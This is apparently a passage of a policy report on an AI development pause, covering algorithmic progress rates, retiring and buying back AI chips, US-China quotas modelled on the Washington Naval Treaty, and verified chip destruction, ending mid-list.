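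Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of public methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient over six years, or a factor of 1.9 each year. The runs used at most 10^19 FLOP, and Patel and Han think careful data selection may help large models less.

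#### The acceleration of 2026

Evidence from AI companies suggests that algorithmic progress may be faster than earlier estimates. Kaplan wrote that it has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. In November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. More computation also lowers the loss, so *g* is not necessarily seven times higher, but it would be rash to assume that a rate measured before 2024 still holds.

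For unrestricted development, six is a better planning figure than three. The lower estimates are mostly for older or very small models, and the highest estimate depends on a few inefficient models.

### What *g* would be during a pause

A pause would change the conditions that produced all these numbers. The MIRI draft would outlaw most research on better training methods, as well as testing any method on a run above 10^24 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on computation could substantially slow algorithmic progress, because researchers may not recognize a valuable method until they try it at scale. If they are right, retiring chips would lower *g* as well as offset it.

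Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this effect is small. In a hypothetical example, a company trains its 2026 model with three times as much computation as its 2025 model and measures a 3.3-fold efficiency gain. If it had tested the new methods at the 2025 scale, it would have measured a 2.5-fold gain. The difference is modest because companies compare models only a year or so apart. But Davidson assumes that computation stays constant. If a pause cut the largest legal training run a hundredfold, from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP, the effect could be much larger.

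That would help only while everyone obeyed. Methods that look unimpressive in small legal experiments could be very powerful if a violator used them on 100,000 chips. Inspectors who measured *g* on permitted runs would then underestimate how much the overhang had grown.

The strongest reason to expect a high *g* is that AI systems can do some of the research themselves, using inference that most proposals would still permit. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish expects progress to keep accelerating as AI systems take over more of the research, even without much larger training runs. Selecting better training data looks especially easy to automate, since a model can try many datasets and keep the best.

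According to backslashN, Plan A would publish better algorithms, on the grounds that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. Publication would reduce the advantage of a secret research program, but it would also give every hidden cluster the latest methods.

Nobody has measured *g* under a research ban, so the value of 1.2 is a hope rather than an estimate. Lowering *g* from 3 to 1.2 would let governments keep nearly 100 times as many chips after five years. A research ban that worked even moderately well would therefore save far more hardware than any improvement in how governments retire chips.

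Setting the rate would also require data that companies keep secret. When METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). During a pause, the technical body would need this kind of information, but publishing it could raise *g*.

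### How much would wear out anyway?

Some chips will fail even if no treaty requires their retirement. Meta reported roughly 200 interruptions from faulty GPUs or their memory during 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. If each interruption meant a dead chip, about 8 percent of the chips would fail each year, enough to offset a *g* of only 1.09. The true loss was probably lower, since technicians can repair some faults.

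Useful lifetimes suggest a higher figure. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) gives three to six years as the likely typical lifespan. If the chips' ages were evenly spread, a six-year life would remove 17 percent of them a year, enough to offset a *g* of 1.2, and a three-year life would remove 33 percent, enough to offset a *g* of 1.5. Early losses would be lower, though, because so much of the stock is new.

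Investors dispute how long chips last because a longer assumed life makes AI companies look more profitable. In *What happens to old AI chips?*, Ma (2025) reports that the investor Michael Burry expects large technology companies to understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The research firm Alpine Macro replied that old chips stay useful for inference and that Google still runs seven- to eight-year-old TPUs at full utilization.

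Alpine Macro's evidence is more relevant to a pause, because owners with no newer chips to buy would keep running their old ones. Burry's side of the argument worries about resale prices, which could collapse even if no chips broke.

Alpine Macro also says that software updates have made Nvidia's five-year-old A100 two to three times as fast as it was at first. That is a gain of 15 to 25 percent a year on the same hardware, about enough to offset the computing capacity lost to wear each year if chips last six years. Planners should therefore not count on wear to reduce capacity by more than a small amount.

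### Why retirement alone cannot keep up

Governments can only retire chips they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. At *g* = 3, the legal stock would fall below 100,000 H100-equivalents in less than five years and below 10,000 in less than seven. At *g* = 6, it would reach those levels in about three and four years, respectively. After that, a single hidden site could hold more computing power than all declared data centers combined.

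The hidden chips would also become more dangerous each year, even if every declared chip were destroyed. After five years at *g* = 3, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could do what 2.4 million could have done at the start.

#### When the limit reaches gaming computers

The limits on training runs and unmonitored clusters would have to fall at the same rate as the stock. Anthropic has already proposed one such reduction. According to IT之家, it called 10^26 FLOP a starting point for regulation when it supported California's AI law SB 53, but it has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. At *g* = 3, the threshold above which the MIRI draft bans training runs would have to fall from 10^24 FLOP to 10^22, the level at which supervision now begins, after just over four years.

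At *g* = 3, the cap of 16 H100-equivalents on unmonitored clusters would fall to 8, which Scher and colleagues mention as a possible lower cap, in under eight months, and it would soon cover ordinary computers. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, performs about 165 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a sixth of an H100's rate. The cap would fall to one such card after about four years at *g* = 3, two and a half years at *g* = 6, or 25 years at *g* = 1.2.

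Governments would then have to register, restrict or confiscate hardware in millions of homes. Epoch AI's count of the world's AI chips does not include gaming cards. One alternative is to make the cards worse at AI, but users might find a way around such a limit. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast its gaming cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and miners had bypassed the limit by the following year.

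A single card at the cap would still be far from able to train a frontier model. At 40 percent utilization, one RTX 4090 performs about 2 × 10^21 FLOP a year, so a run that takes 10^26 FLOP today would have to become 48,000 times as efficient for the card to finish it in a year. That would take ten years at *g* = 3, six years at *g* = 6 and about 59 years at *g* = 1.2. The model would also have to fit into the card's 24 gigabytes of memory. Barnett thinks governance based on computing power would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Only slower research can delay that point, although retiring chips can still delay when declared data centers become more dangerous.

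### Dividing the cuts between countries

Any retirement schedule must specify whose chips are retired first. Of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, about 11.5 million were in the United States and 1.6 million in China, if each country's share of chips in use matched its share of deliveries since 2022. Suppose the two countries agreed to cut their combined stock by two thirds in the first year, the rate for *g* = 3.

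If both countries retired the same percentage of their chips, the United States would keep 3.8 million chips and China about 530,000. Each country's effective compute would stay constant, and so would the American lead of about seven to one. If both countries instead had the same ceiling, China would retire nothing in the first year, while the United States would cut its stock to 2.8 million. Both would have to make cuts from the second year on, and would then hold the same amount.

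American negotiators would find equal ceilings hard to defend at home. But the ceilings would reduce American security less than one might expect from the chip counts, because a larger stock helps mainly with research and very little with a first frontier training run.

#### The Washington Naval Treaty

Governments negotiated a very similar problem in 1922. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships and battlecruisers, and set these ceilings on total tonnage:

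| Country | Ceiling (tons) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

The Washington Naval Treaty set ratios fairly close to the fleets' existing strength and did not require the fleets to match them at once. Britain at first kept 580,450 tons and the United States 500,650, and the two would become equal only as new ships replaced old ones. The United States and China could likewise start near a ratio of seven to one and move toward an agreed ratio over several years. If they immediately adopted the treaty's American-Japanese ratio of five to three, China would retire no chips in the first year.

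Japan had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage but accepted 60 percent after the United States and Britain promised in return not to build new fortifications at most of their bases in the western Pacific. China might likewise accept a lower share of chips in exchange for another concession, such as American cuts that are hard to reverse.

The treaty also named the individual ships that each navy had to scrap. The American list for 1922 included the *Maine*, already 20 years old, and the *Washington*, an unfinished modern battleship. Including unfinished ships mattered because a navy allowed to choose would have given up only its obsolete ones. But Japan refused to scrap its new battleship *Mutsu*. To keep the balance, the other powers let the United States finish two more modern ships and Britain build two.

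Chip owners would also prefer to retire their oldest hardware first, because that is cheaper and saves electricity. But some of those chips would soon have failed anyway. A treaty should at least count H100-equivalents rather than chips, since an A100 has less than a third of the computing power of an H100. The order hardly matters for large cuts. If the stock had tripled in a year, retiring two thirds of it would remove all the older chips and half of those added that year.

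AI chips are much harder to count than battleships were. The highest estimate of smuggled H100s, one million, is more than half of China's estimated stock. A ratio would be meaningless until the two governments agreed on a starting inventory.

Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, partly because its navy resented the lower ratio, and the limits expired two years later. China could come to resent a permanent American lead in the same way. However, Japan had shipyards ready to build a larger fleet. If chip production were still halted, a country that left a chip agreement could only stop retiring the chips it had.

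## Government purchase of chips

Retiring chips takes valuable property from its owners, so a government has to decide whether to compensate them. Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for a chip buyback. Scher and colleagues discuss the idea in one paragraph of an appendix. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, a blog post from April 2026, suggests in one sentence that governments buy out the companies and pay anyone who hands over unaccounted-for chips, "perhaps with a big mark-up". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a government "compute reserve" in more depth, but the reserve would buy new chips, not existing ones. This section uses chip prices, American compensation law, and earlier government purchases of uranium and cars to work out what a buyback could look like.

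### What payment adds to a ban

Under a ban without compensation, the owner of a hidden cluster has a reason not to declare it, since they might then keep the chips. If the government pays for chips, someone with 100 smuggled H100s could hand them in for a million dollars or more instead of running them in secret and risking prison.

Small private clusters are also the hardest for inspectors to find. Scher and colleagues rate storage and compensation programs as very useful for gathering domestic clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents and somewhat useful for clusters of 1,000. They think such programs could make up a large part of a country's effort to gather its chips. A government could also buy broken chips cheaply, so that nobody repairs them and uses them secretly.

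The same programs are rated only somewhat useful for checking on other countries, at every cluster size. Payment can persuade a smuggler or a startup with spare servers to sell chips, but a government with a secret project has no reason to sell.

Payment should also reduce resistance from declared owners. The five companies that own 71 percent of the stock of AI chips can afford a long fight in Congress and the courts. Shareholders and lenders who only want a return on their hardware might accept the market price, but a company that expects superintelligence to be worth trillions of dollars would still object to selling at that price.

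Some owners would not need to be paid in cash. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests tax incentives or infrastructure support for universities and small startups that move their chips into large data centers. Governments could also offer them cheap computing time, so that they would not need their own chips. A university that gave up 200 H100s might well prefer guaranteed time on a supervised cluster to a cash payment.

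### What the world's chips cost

A simple estimate multiplies the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 by a price of $30,000:

*20 million × $30,000 = $600 billion*

This is far too high for that stock, because newer chips deliver more computing power per dollar. In Epoch AI's sales data, an H100 costs about $25,000. Nvidia's newer B200 costs $37,000 but counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, which works out to $14,600 per H100-equivalent. Google and Amazon pay even less per H100-equivalent for chips they design themselves.

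The chips in the data cost $304 billion in total and amount to 18.1 million H100-equivalents, or about $16,800 each. The data for the last quarter of 2025 are incomplete. If the missing 1.9 million H100-equivalents cost the average 2025 price of $13,800 each, the whole stock cost about $330 billion.

An owner would not expect the full purchase price for a used chip. Two other measures are book value, which is what remains on a company's accounts after depreciation, and resale value. The book values below assume that chips lose a fifth of their price each year. The resale values also allow for competition from newer models. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so a buyer should pay less for an old chip even if it has not worn at all:

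*resale value = purchase price ÷ 1.3^(age in years) × share of five-year life left*

For an H100 bought for $25,000 in the middle of 2024, this gives about $11,800 at the end of 2025.

| Year of sale | H100-equivalents | Purchase cost | Book value, end of 2025 | Estimated resale value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.3 million | $10 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| 2023 | 1.3 million | $32 billion | $16 billion | $8 billion |
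| 2024 | 5.3 million | $108 billion | $76 billion | $51 billion |
| 2025 | 13.1 million | $181 billion | $163 billion | $142 billion |
| Total (rounded) | 20 million | $330 billion | $260 billion | $200 billion |

These totals are rough because Epoch AI does not subtract chips that owners have scrapped, and it counts Google's chips at the price Google pays its suppliers, which may be well below what an outside buyer would offer.

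The purchase cost also grows quickly. If buyers received another 20 to 40 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and the price per unit fell by the usual amount to about $10,600, buying the whole stock would cost roughly $540 to $750 billion by the end of the year. The $600 billion estimate, which is wrong for the 2025 stock, would therefore be about right for the stock in December 2026.

Buying the entire 2025 stock of AI chips at its original price would cost about as much as four months of 2026 spending on AI chips and data centers, which Epoch AI put at close to $1 trillion a year.

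### What a used chip is worth

Good evidence on resale prices is scarce, since most large owners keep their chips or rent them out. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* uses rental prices instead, on the grounds that renting a chip is a close substitute for buying a used one. By December 17, 2025, renting an H100 cost $2.10 an hour, down from a peak of more than $8, and renting an A100 cost $1.35 an hour.

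Nvidia argues that old training chips are reused for inference and other work. Princeton CITP replies that there are too few buyers for these uses relative to the number of chips Nvidia sells, and that the companies with the power and cooling to run used chips are largely the same ones trying to get rid of them. A new generation arrives every 12 to 18 months and does more work per watt, so a data center short of electricity may benefit from replacing old chips that still work. Princeton CITP concludes that rental prices had collapsed to operating costs plus a small margin, and that the hardware was "effectively being given away".

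That claim is too strong. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for an H100 and its share of the cooling costs about 13 cents an hour. If space, staff and repairs cost another 65 cents an hour, and the chip is rented out only 70 percent of the time at $2.10 an hour, it would earn about $6,000 a year after these costs. A buyer who paid $11,800 would get the money back in about two years.

Hourly GPU rental prices also turned upward soon afterwards, and by May 2026 they had risen by about 30 percent that year, according to Epoch AI. CNAS (2026), a Washington research organization, found that chip production was replacing electrical power as the tightest limit on new computing capacity. A shortage of new chips makes old ones worth more, so an estimate of $200 billion may be too low for a purchase during 2026.

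### How a pause would change the price

A pause would reduce demand for chips by banning some of their uses. How far prices fell would depend on which uses remained legal. If almost none did, owners would have millions of chips and few lawful customers. If resale prices fell to a tenth of their earlier level, buying the 2025 stock would cost only $20 billion.

Under a looser pause, prices might fall only slightly or might rise. If the five leading developers, with 38 percent of the running chips, used two thirds of them for research on more capable models, as in Dean and Larsen's example, banning that research would free about a quarter of the world's chips. Growing demand for inference could absorb those within a year or so. Halting chip production would also remove competition from better chips, which is Princeton CITP's main reason for expecting low prices.

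A buyback would be cheap under a strict pause and expensive under one that kept AI services running, but the looser pause is politically easier to agree on. If a government planned to buy a large share of the chips and leave the rest in use, its purchases would also raise the price of the chips it had not yet bought.

### Buildings, power and unfinished contracts

Epoch AI notes that the price of a chip excludes the server that houses it, the network, the building and the power supply. The 2026 estimates above imply that the industry spends close to $1 trillion a year, with $210 to $425 billion going to new chips and more than half the total to other things.

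Some of that would keep its value, because a substation or a gas turbine can serve other customers and ordinary cloud computing could use part of the floor space. But a liquid-cooled hall built for racks of AI chips in a remote county has few other uses, and its owners would presumably ask for compensation for it too. So would towns that had borrowed money to extend roads and water mains to it.

Commitments to buy computing power in the future are even larger. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in its securities filing of November 2, 2026, according to Fortune. This one customer's commitments are more than two and a half times the purchase cost of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

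A buyback would not have to cover the sum that companies have committed to spend on computing. Much of that computing has not been delivered yet, and a halt to production would prevent suppliers from making the chips needed to provide it. The commitments are also expected income for suppliers such as Google and Amazon. A chip's market value reflects what people will pay to use it, so a government that bought these companies' chips at market value would already have paid for much of the rent they expected to collect. Compensating them for the lost contracts as well would mean paying for much of that rent twice.

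Even if governments bought the chips, a supplier that had borrowed to build data centers for Anthropic would still have debts and no customer. Governments might rescue such companies to prevent a financial crisis, and they should budget for that separately from the cost of the chips.

### Compulsory purchase in the United States

If owners refused to sell, the American government could take the chips by eminent domain, but the Fifth Amendment would require it to pay "just compensation". In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that this protection covers movable goods as well as land.

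Congress would probably have to pass a new law to authorize the purchases. The Defense Production Act lets the president buy critical technology for government use or resale, but the purpose of those purchases is to build up or protect industries that national defense needs. The Act could support buying chips for a public computing center, but it fits poorly with a program to remove them from use.

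#### Restricting chips without paying

A government might owe chip owners no compensation if it only restricted how they used their chips. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered most American gold mines to close, to free workers and equipment for the war. The owners sued, and in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) the Supreme Court held that the order was not a taking, because the government had never occupied or used the mines. A ban on large training runs looks similar to that order. A rule that forbade all use of privately owned chips for decades would be easier to challenge, and nobody can be sure how the courts would decide.

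Physically removing the chips, by contrast, would almost certainly require payment. The MIRI draft's transfer of small clusters to supervised data centers falls in between, since the owners would keep title to the chips and could still use them remotely.

#### Which market price?

Just compensation normally means fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. It usually excludes lost profits. But the pause itself could change the chips' market value before the government buys them.

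Owners would rely on *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961), under which, once the government has committed itself to a project, courts must ignore any fall in value caused by the prospect of the taking. For example, a utility whose land loses value because people expect a dam to flood it is still owed the earlier price. If Congress passed the pause and the purchase in one law, chip owners could argue that the two were a single project and claim what their chips were worth before it.

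The government would prefer to rely on *United States v. Commodities Trading Corp.* (1950). During the Second World War, it requisitioned about 760,000 pounds of black pepper from a trading company. The legal maximum price was 6.63 cents a pound, but a lower court awarded 15 cents because the owner could have kept the pepper until price controls ended. The Supreme Court ruled that the controlled price was just compensation. By analogy, if a general pause had already made most uses of chips illegal, the government would owe only what the chips were worth under the pause.

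By the figures above, American chips would be worth about $145 billion before a pause and $14 billion after a strict one, so this legal question could change the government's cost by about $130 billion. A government that wanted to pay less would enact the pause first and decide on purchases later. But it would lose much of the goodwill that compensation was meant to create, and owners who expected this would have a reason to hide their chips or send them abroad.

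#### Customers' contracts

Companies that rent chips would have a weaker claim to compensation than companies that own them. In the First World War, the government requisitioned a steel maker's entire output for 1918, and a customer with a valuable contract to buy some of it got no steel. The Supreme Court refused the customer compensation in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), because the government had prevented the contract from being fulfilled but had not taken it. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their computing power, could be in the same position.

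### Buying weapons uranium

In the largest purchase of a dangerous stockpile, the United States agreed in 1993 to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian nuclear weapons, roughly enough for 20,000 warheads at 25 kilograms each. Russian plants mixed it with less enriched uranium until it was suitable only for power stations, and American monitors visited the plants to check the work. By the last shipment in December 2013, Russia had delivered more than 14,000 tonnes of reactor fuel, which supplied about a tenth of American electricity for much of that period.

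Russia earned about $17 billion, or $34,000 per kilogram of weapons uranium. Electricity companies that needed the fuel anyway paid most of this, so taxpayers paid relatively little for one of the biggest disarmament measures ever.

Prices still caused trouble because the first contract set terms in advance and the uranium market then moved. Deliveries stalled in 1998 in a dispute over payment for part of the uranium's value and resumed after the United States agreed to pay $325 million. The two sides later linked the price to the market. A chip agreement lasting several years would need a similar formula from the start, because chip prices change much faster than uranium prices.

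The purchase worked because Russia had little reason to replace what it sold. The Soviet Union had stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in the late 1980s, and Russia had far more than it needed and badly needed cash. Outside experts estimate that Russia still has nearly 700 tonnes, so the deal removed about two fifths of its stock. Russia never published the total, and outsiders could not work out from the sale of 500 declared tonnes how much more it had.

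Chips differ from uranium in two ways that would make a similar deal harder. Diluted uranium is still useful to the buyer but can't be used in a bomb unless it is enriched again, whereas a chip that serves customers can still train a model. The uranium purchase also took 20 years, and chips last perhaps three to six, so a chip buyback that slow would mostly pay for hardware that was about to fail.

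#### The uranium in Kazakhstan

A much smaller purchase was over within weeks. In 1993 the government of newly independent Kazakhstan told American diplomats that a metal plant at Ust-Kamenogorsk held about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, left over from a Soviet submarine fuel program. That was enough for about 20 bombs, and the building was poorly guarded.

In the autumn of 1994, a team of about 30 Americans packed the uranium into steel containers, and three military cargo planes flew it to the United States. The operation, Project Sapphire, was secret until the uranium had arrived. Kazakhstan reportedly received about $25 million in cash and aid, or roughly $42,000 per kilogram, slightly more than Russia got.

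The seller in this case had no enrichment plant and did not want to build weapons, so the purchase permanently emptied the site. A country with a few thousand AI chips and no frontier developer is in a similar position. A coalition could offer to buy all the country's chips at once and keep the offer secret until they had left, so that thieves and speculators would have no time to act.

Neither case gives much reason to think a government could buy a rival's chips. The United States could afford Huawei's chips and the three weaker Nvidia models made for the Chinese market (the A800, H800 and H20), which cost about $45 billion according to Epoch AI's data. But China does not need the money as Russia did in 1993, and if it sold its chips while the United States kept its own, it would have nothing to bargain with.

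### Cash for Clunkers

In the summer of 2009, the US government paid people to scrap old cars and buy new ones that used less fuel. The Car Allowance Rebate System, better known as "Cash for Clunkers", offered $3,500 or $4,500 for a car that got 18 miles per gallon or less. Dealers had to destroy the old car's engine. Congress provided $1 billion, which ran out within days, and then another $2 billion. In about a month, the program paid $2.85 billion for nearly 680,000 cars.

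The program was popular, but most of the buyers would have bought a car within months anyway. *The Effects of Fiscal Stimulus* (Atif Mian and Amir Sufi, 2012) compared cities that had many eligible cars with cities that had few. It found that the program led to about 370,000 extra purchases in July and August 2009, which means the government spent about $7,700 for each extra sale. Sales then fell below normal, and by March 2010 almost the entire gain had disappeared.

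Two other studies agree, using different comparisons. In *Evaluating "Cash-for-Clunkers"* (2013), Shanjun Li, Joshua Linn and Elisheba Spiller used Canada, which had no such program at that scale, to estimate what American sales would have been without the program. They estimated that 45 percent of the money went to people who would have bought a new car in those two months anyway. In *Cash for Corollas* (2017), Mark Hoekstra, Steven Puller and Jeremy West compared Texas households whose old cars just met the fuel limit with those whose cars just missed it. They found that lower sales over the next seven to nine months canceled the whole increase. Buyers had also chosen smaller, cheaper cars to qualify, so the industry earned less than it would have without the program.

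The program did better as a scrappage scheme, since it destroyed 680,000 engines, but most of them were near the end of their lives. Nobody would give up a car worth $8,000 for $4,500, so the offer attracted only vehicles worth less than $4,500. Any voluntary chip purchase at a fixed price would likewise attract only chips worth less than that price.

Replacement would be a far more serious problem for chips, because Cash for Clunkers was meant to sell new cars and a chip buyback would have the opposite aim. If the factories were still open, owners could spend the proceeds on better hardware. The 2025 stock originally cost $330 billion, which would buy about 24 million H100-equivalents at that year's average price, more than the government had removed. Factories could not produce that many at once, so some of the money would only raise prices. Higher prices would also encourage chip makers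 to expand, however. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* makes a related criticism of its own compute reserve, which would raise the cost of computing while total capacity continued to grow. A large chip purchase therefore makes little sense until production has stopped.

### How to set the price

Paying a single price per chip would repeat the mistake of Cash for Clunkers. At $10,000 a chip, owners would sell their A100s, which have about a third of the computing power of an H100, and keep their B200s. The government would then pay nearly $32,000 for each H100-equivalent it removed.

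Paying by computing power solves that problem but creates another, because owners paid very different amounts for the same power:

| Chip | Price per chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | $12,000 | 0.15 | $80,000 |
| Nvidia A100 | $12,000 | 0.32 | $38,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | $20,000 | 0.77 | $26,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | $25,000 | 1.0 | $25,000 |
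| Nvidia B300 | $43,000 | 2.5 | $17,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | $37,000 | 2.5 | $14,600 |
| Google TPU v7 | $11,700 | 2.3 | $5,000 |

At a uniform price of $17,000 per H100-equivalent, Google would get more than three times what it paid for its newest chips, while the Chinese owner of an H20 would get about a fifth of what it paid. The H100-equivalent rating also undervalues the H20, whose large memory makes it better at inference than its speed suggests. Huawei's chips and the models Nvidia designed for China together made up about 5 percent of the world's AI computing power but 14 percent of what buyers had paid for it, so Beijing would be right to object to a uniform price in any shared fund.

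Paying a fixed fraction of each chip model's original price, reduced for age, would treat owners more evenly. The government would then have to specify which models it would buy instead of letting owners choose, as the Washington Naval Treaty did with ships.

#### Hoarding

Announcing a price in advance can lead people to take chips out of use and store them until the government starts buying. If officials said in January that they would pay $25,000 for any H100 in June, dealers would buy used ones at $12,000 and hold them until then, and smugglers would bring in more from abroad. Owners who expected a second, better offer would wait for it.

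Cash for Clunkers accepted a car only if the same owner had registered and insured it for the previous year, so people could not buy wrecks and turn them in for profit. A chip program could likewise pay only for chips that the seller owned before a set date earlier than the program's announcement, with serial numbers in sales records as proof. The price should also fall over time so that owners lose money by waiting. For example, the program could pay full value during the first 120 days, the period the MIRI draft allows for gathering chips, and 10 percent less each month afterwards.

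#### Paying extra for hidden chips

Smuggled chips have no clean ownership records, so these rules would exclude their holders, the people it is most important for a buyback to attract. The buyback would need a separate offer for them that includes a promise not to prosecute. Buying the 100,000 to 1 million H100s thought to have been smuggled into China would cost $5 billion to $50 billion at $50,000 each, twice the original price. Even $50 billion might be worth paying, since those chips are the hardest to find.

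However, a mark-up gives honest owners an incentive to cheat. A company could report 1,000 registered H100s as stolen, pass them to a friend and share $50 million. Officials could prevent most of this by checking serial numbers and paying the higher price only for chips that no declared owner had ever held. They would also have to end the offer on a fixed date, or it would keep rewarding smuggling.

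#### Dealing with the largest owners

An open offer at an advertised price would not work well for the five companies that own most of the stock. They would negotiate individually, and each would know that the program could not succeed without its chips, so the threat of compulsory purchase would matter more than the advertised price. An open offer does suit the other owners. Their 29 percent of the stock cost very roughly $95 billion, and buying only the clusters too small to supervise in place would cost part of that.

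A government that bought chips and kept them could recover some of its money by renting them out. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes a compute reserve that would let customers use its chips for graphics or less risky AI work. A million H100s rented out 70 percent of the time at $2.10 an hour each would bring in about $13 billion a year, roughly half of what they cost new. That income would make the purchase much easier to finance, but it would also give the treasury the same interest in running the chips that their private owners had, unless the law required the government to destroy them.

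## Destroying chips so that others can verify it

A government that owns its country's chips can still run them, so a rival will want proof that retired chips no longer exist. Article V of the MIRI draft counts broken, surplus and decommissioned chips as working until the technical body certifies their destruction. It requires each destruction to have oversight, use a method the technical body has approved, and be recorded in a certificate. It also bars owners from salvaging or reselling parts without specific permission.

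The agreement would ban unsupervised destruction because an owner could otherwise hide 1,000 working chips and claim to have shredded them last year. Scher and colleagues leave the details to a future annex, but data centers and arms inspectors already have experience with much of what it would have to cover.

### Which parts matter

An AI chip is a package containing several pieces of silicon. In an H100, the logic die that does the arithmetic measures 814 square millimeters. Stacks of memory sit beside it on a thin layer of silicon that connects them, and the whole package sits on a circuit board.

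The logic die is the most important part to destroy, because the chip cannot compute without it. Damaging a small part of the die may not be enough, because it might keep working at reduced speed. Nvidia sells the H100 with only 132 of its 144 processing blocks in use, so that it can sell dies with a few defects.

The memory stacks are worth destroying too. Only three companies make this kind of memory, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, so salvaged stacks could be valuable to anyone building chips in secret after production had stopped. Removing a stack without ruining it is difficult, but a government short of memory would have good reason to try. The package needs no separate treatment, since any method that breaks up all the silicon inside will ruin the package too.

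It is less clear whether to destroy the switches that connect chips. The MIRI draft counts networking equipment as "AI hardware", but its destruction rules cover only AI chips. Switches are harmless in a country that has no AI chips left. If a country keeps some chips, spare switches would help it connect them quickly, so it would make sense to destroy switches designed specifically for AI chips, but not ordinary network switches, which have too many other uses.

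### Ways to destroy a chip

| Method | Certainty | Speed | What the owner can salvage | What an inspector sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical damage | Low to moderate, since technicians can repair some faults | Minutes per server | Almost everything, perhaps including the memory | A normal-looking chip that does not start |
| Drilling or crushing | High for the logic die, lower for memory | Seconds per chip, after removal | Metal, and perhaps memory | A hole or crack in a chip that still has its serial number |
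| Coarse shredding | High for the logic die, lower for memory | About 10 seconds per item | Mixed metal | Strips a few inches long |
| Grinding to 2 millimeters | Very high | Probably slower than shredding | Mixed metal | Grains that nobody can match to a particular chip |
| Incineration | Very high if the furnace is hot enough | Large batches | Metal from the ash | Ash, perhaps with bare dies in it |

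These ratings are judgments, because nobody has published tests of these methods on AI chips. The closest official standards deal with storage devices. The US National Security Agency's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026) tells staff to put solid-state storage through an approved disintegrator or burn it above 500°C. A disintegrator must leave no piece larger than 2 millimeters, according to the NSA's list of approved machines (2025). Seven of the nine models still in production accept circuit boards. The list does not mention AI chips, which often have thick metal heat sinks, so engineers would have to test the machines first.

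Nobody could reassemble a working chip from an H100 logic die shredded into 2-millimeter squares, even though each square still contains nearly 400 million transistors. Coarser shredding is less safe, because a memory stack is only about a centimeter across and could come through whole. Burning chips at 500°C probably ruins them, but the dies may still look intact because silicon melts at 1,414°C.

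An agreement to destroy AI chips needs to stop them from computing, whereas storage standards are designed to stop anyone from recovering data. In draft guidelines from July 2025, NIST, the American standards agency, warned that cutting a storage device or shooting a hole through it may leave data that a laboratory can read. Leftover data matters less for an AI chip, because a logic die with a hole drilled through it almost certainly cannot train a model.

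The most practical procedure would be for technicians to drill through each logic die at the data center, where inspectors can still read the serial number, and then send the remains to a disintegrator. Anyone who stole the remains in transit would get no working chips. NIST similarly suggests protecting data by erasing a drive's encryption key at the user's desk before sending the drive away for disposal.

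### How fast could it go?

The largest data center operators typically replace their core servers every three to five years, according to an industry executive quoted by Snowden (2026). They do not normally destroy everything they remove. Amazon, for example, erases customer data from retired equipment, then tests and repairs used components. The draft's ban on salvage would end this practice for AI chips, though the technical body could safely allow the resale of ordinary processors and power supplies.

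Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Retiring and Shredding the Alpine Storage System* (2024) gives a better idea of how long mass destruction takes. The laboratory had to destroy 32,494 hard drives, weighing about 20 tons. Workers removed each drive by hand and put it in a locked bin, and a contractor shredded the drives. The shredder could destroy one every 10 seconds, or up to 3,500 a day. The whole job, which included about 10,000 drives from other systems, took just under two months, or roughly 700 drives a day. In 2019, destroying about 20,000 drives without a contractor had taken nine months.

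At 700 chips a day, ten such crews would need about four months to destroy 900,000 chips, the number a country would give up if it went from a million to 100,000. Destroying 16 million H100s in the same time would take about 180 crews. Removing chips may take longer than removing drives because technicians have to take off the heat sinks, but even several times as many crews would cost little compared with the chips. Finding enough qualified inspectors to watch all the crews would probably be harder.

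### From the register to the certificate

Suppose a country presents 10,000 H100s for destruction. The process might go like this:

1. Inspectors compare the serial numbers with the register and ask about any that are missing.
2. They test chips in their own servers, after unplugging the network cables so that no chip elsewhere can do the work.
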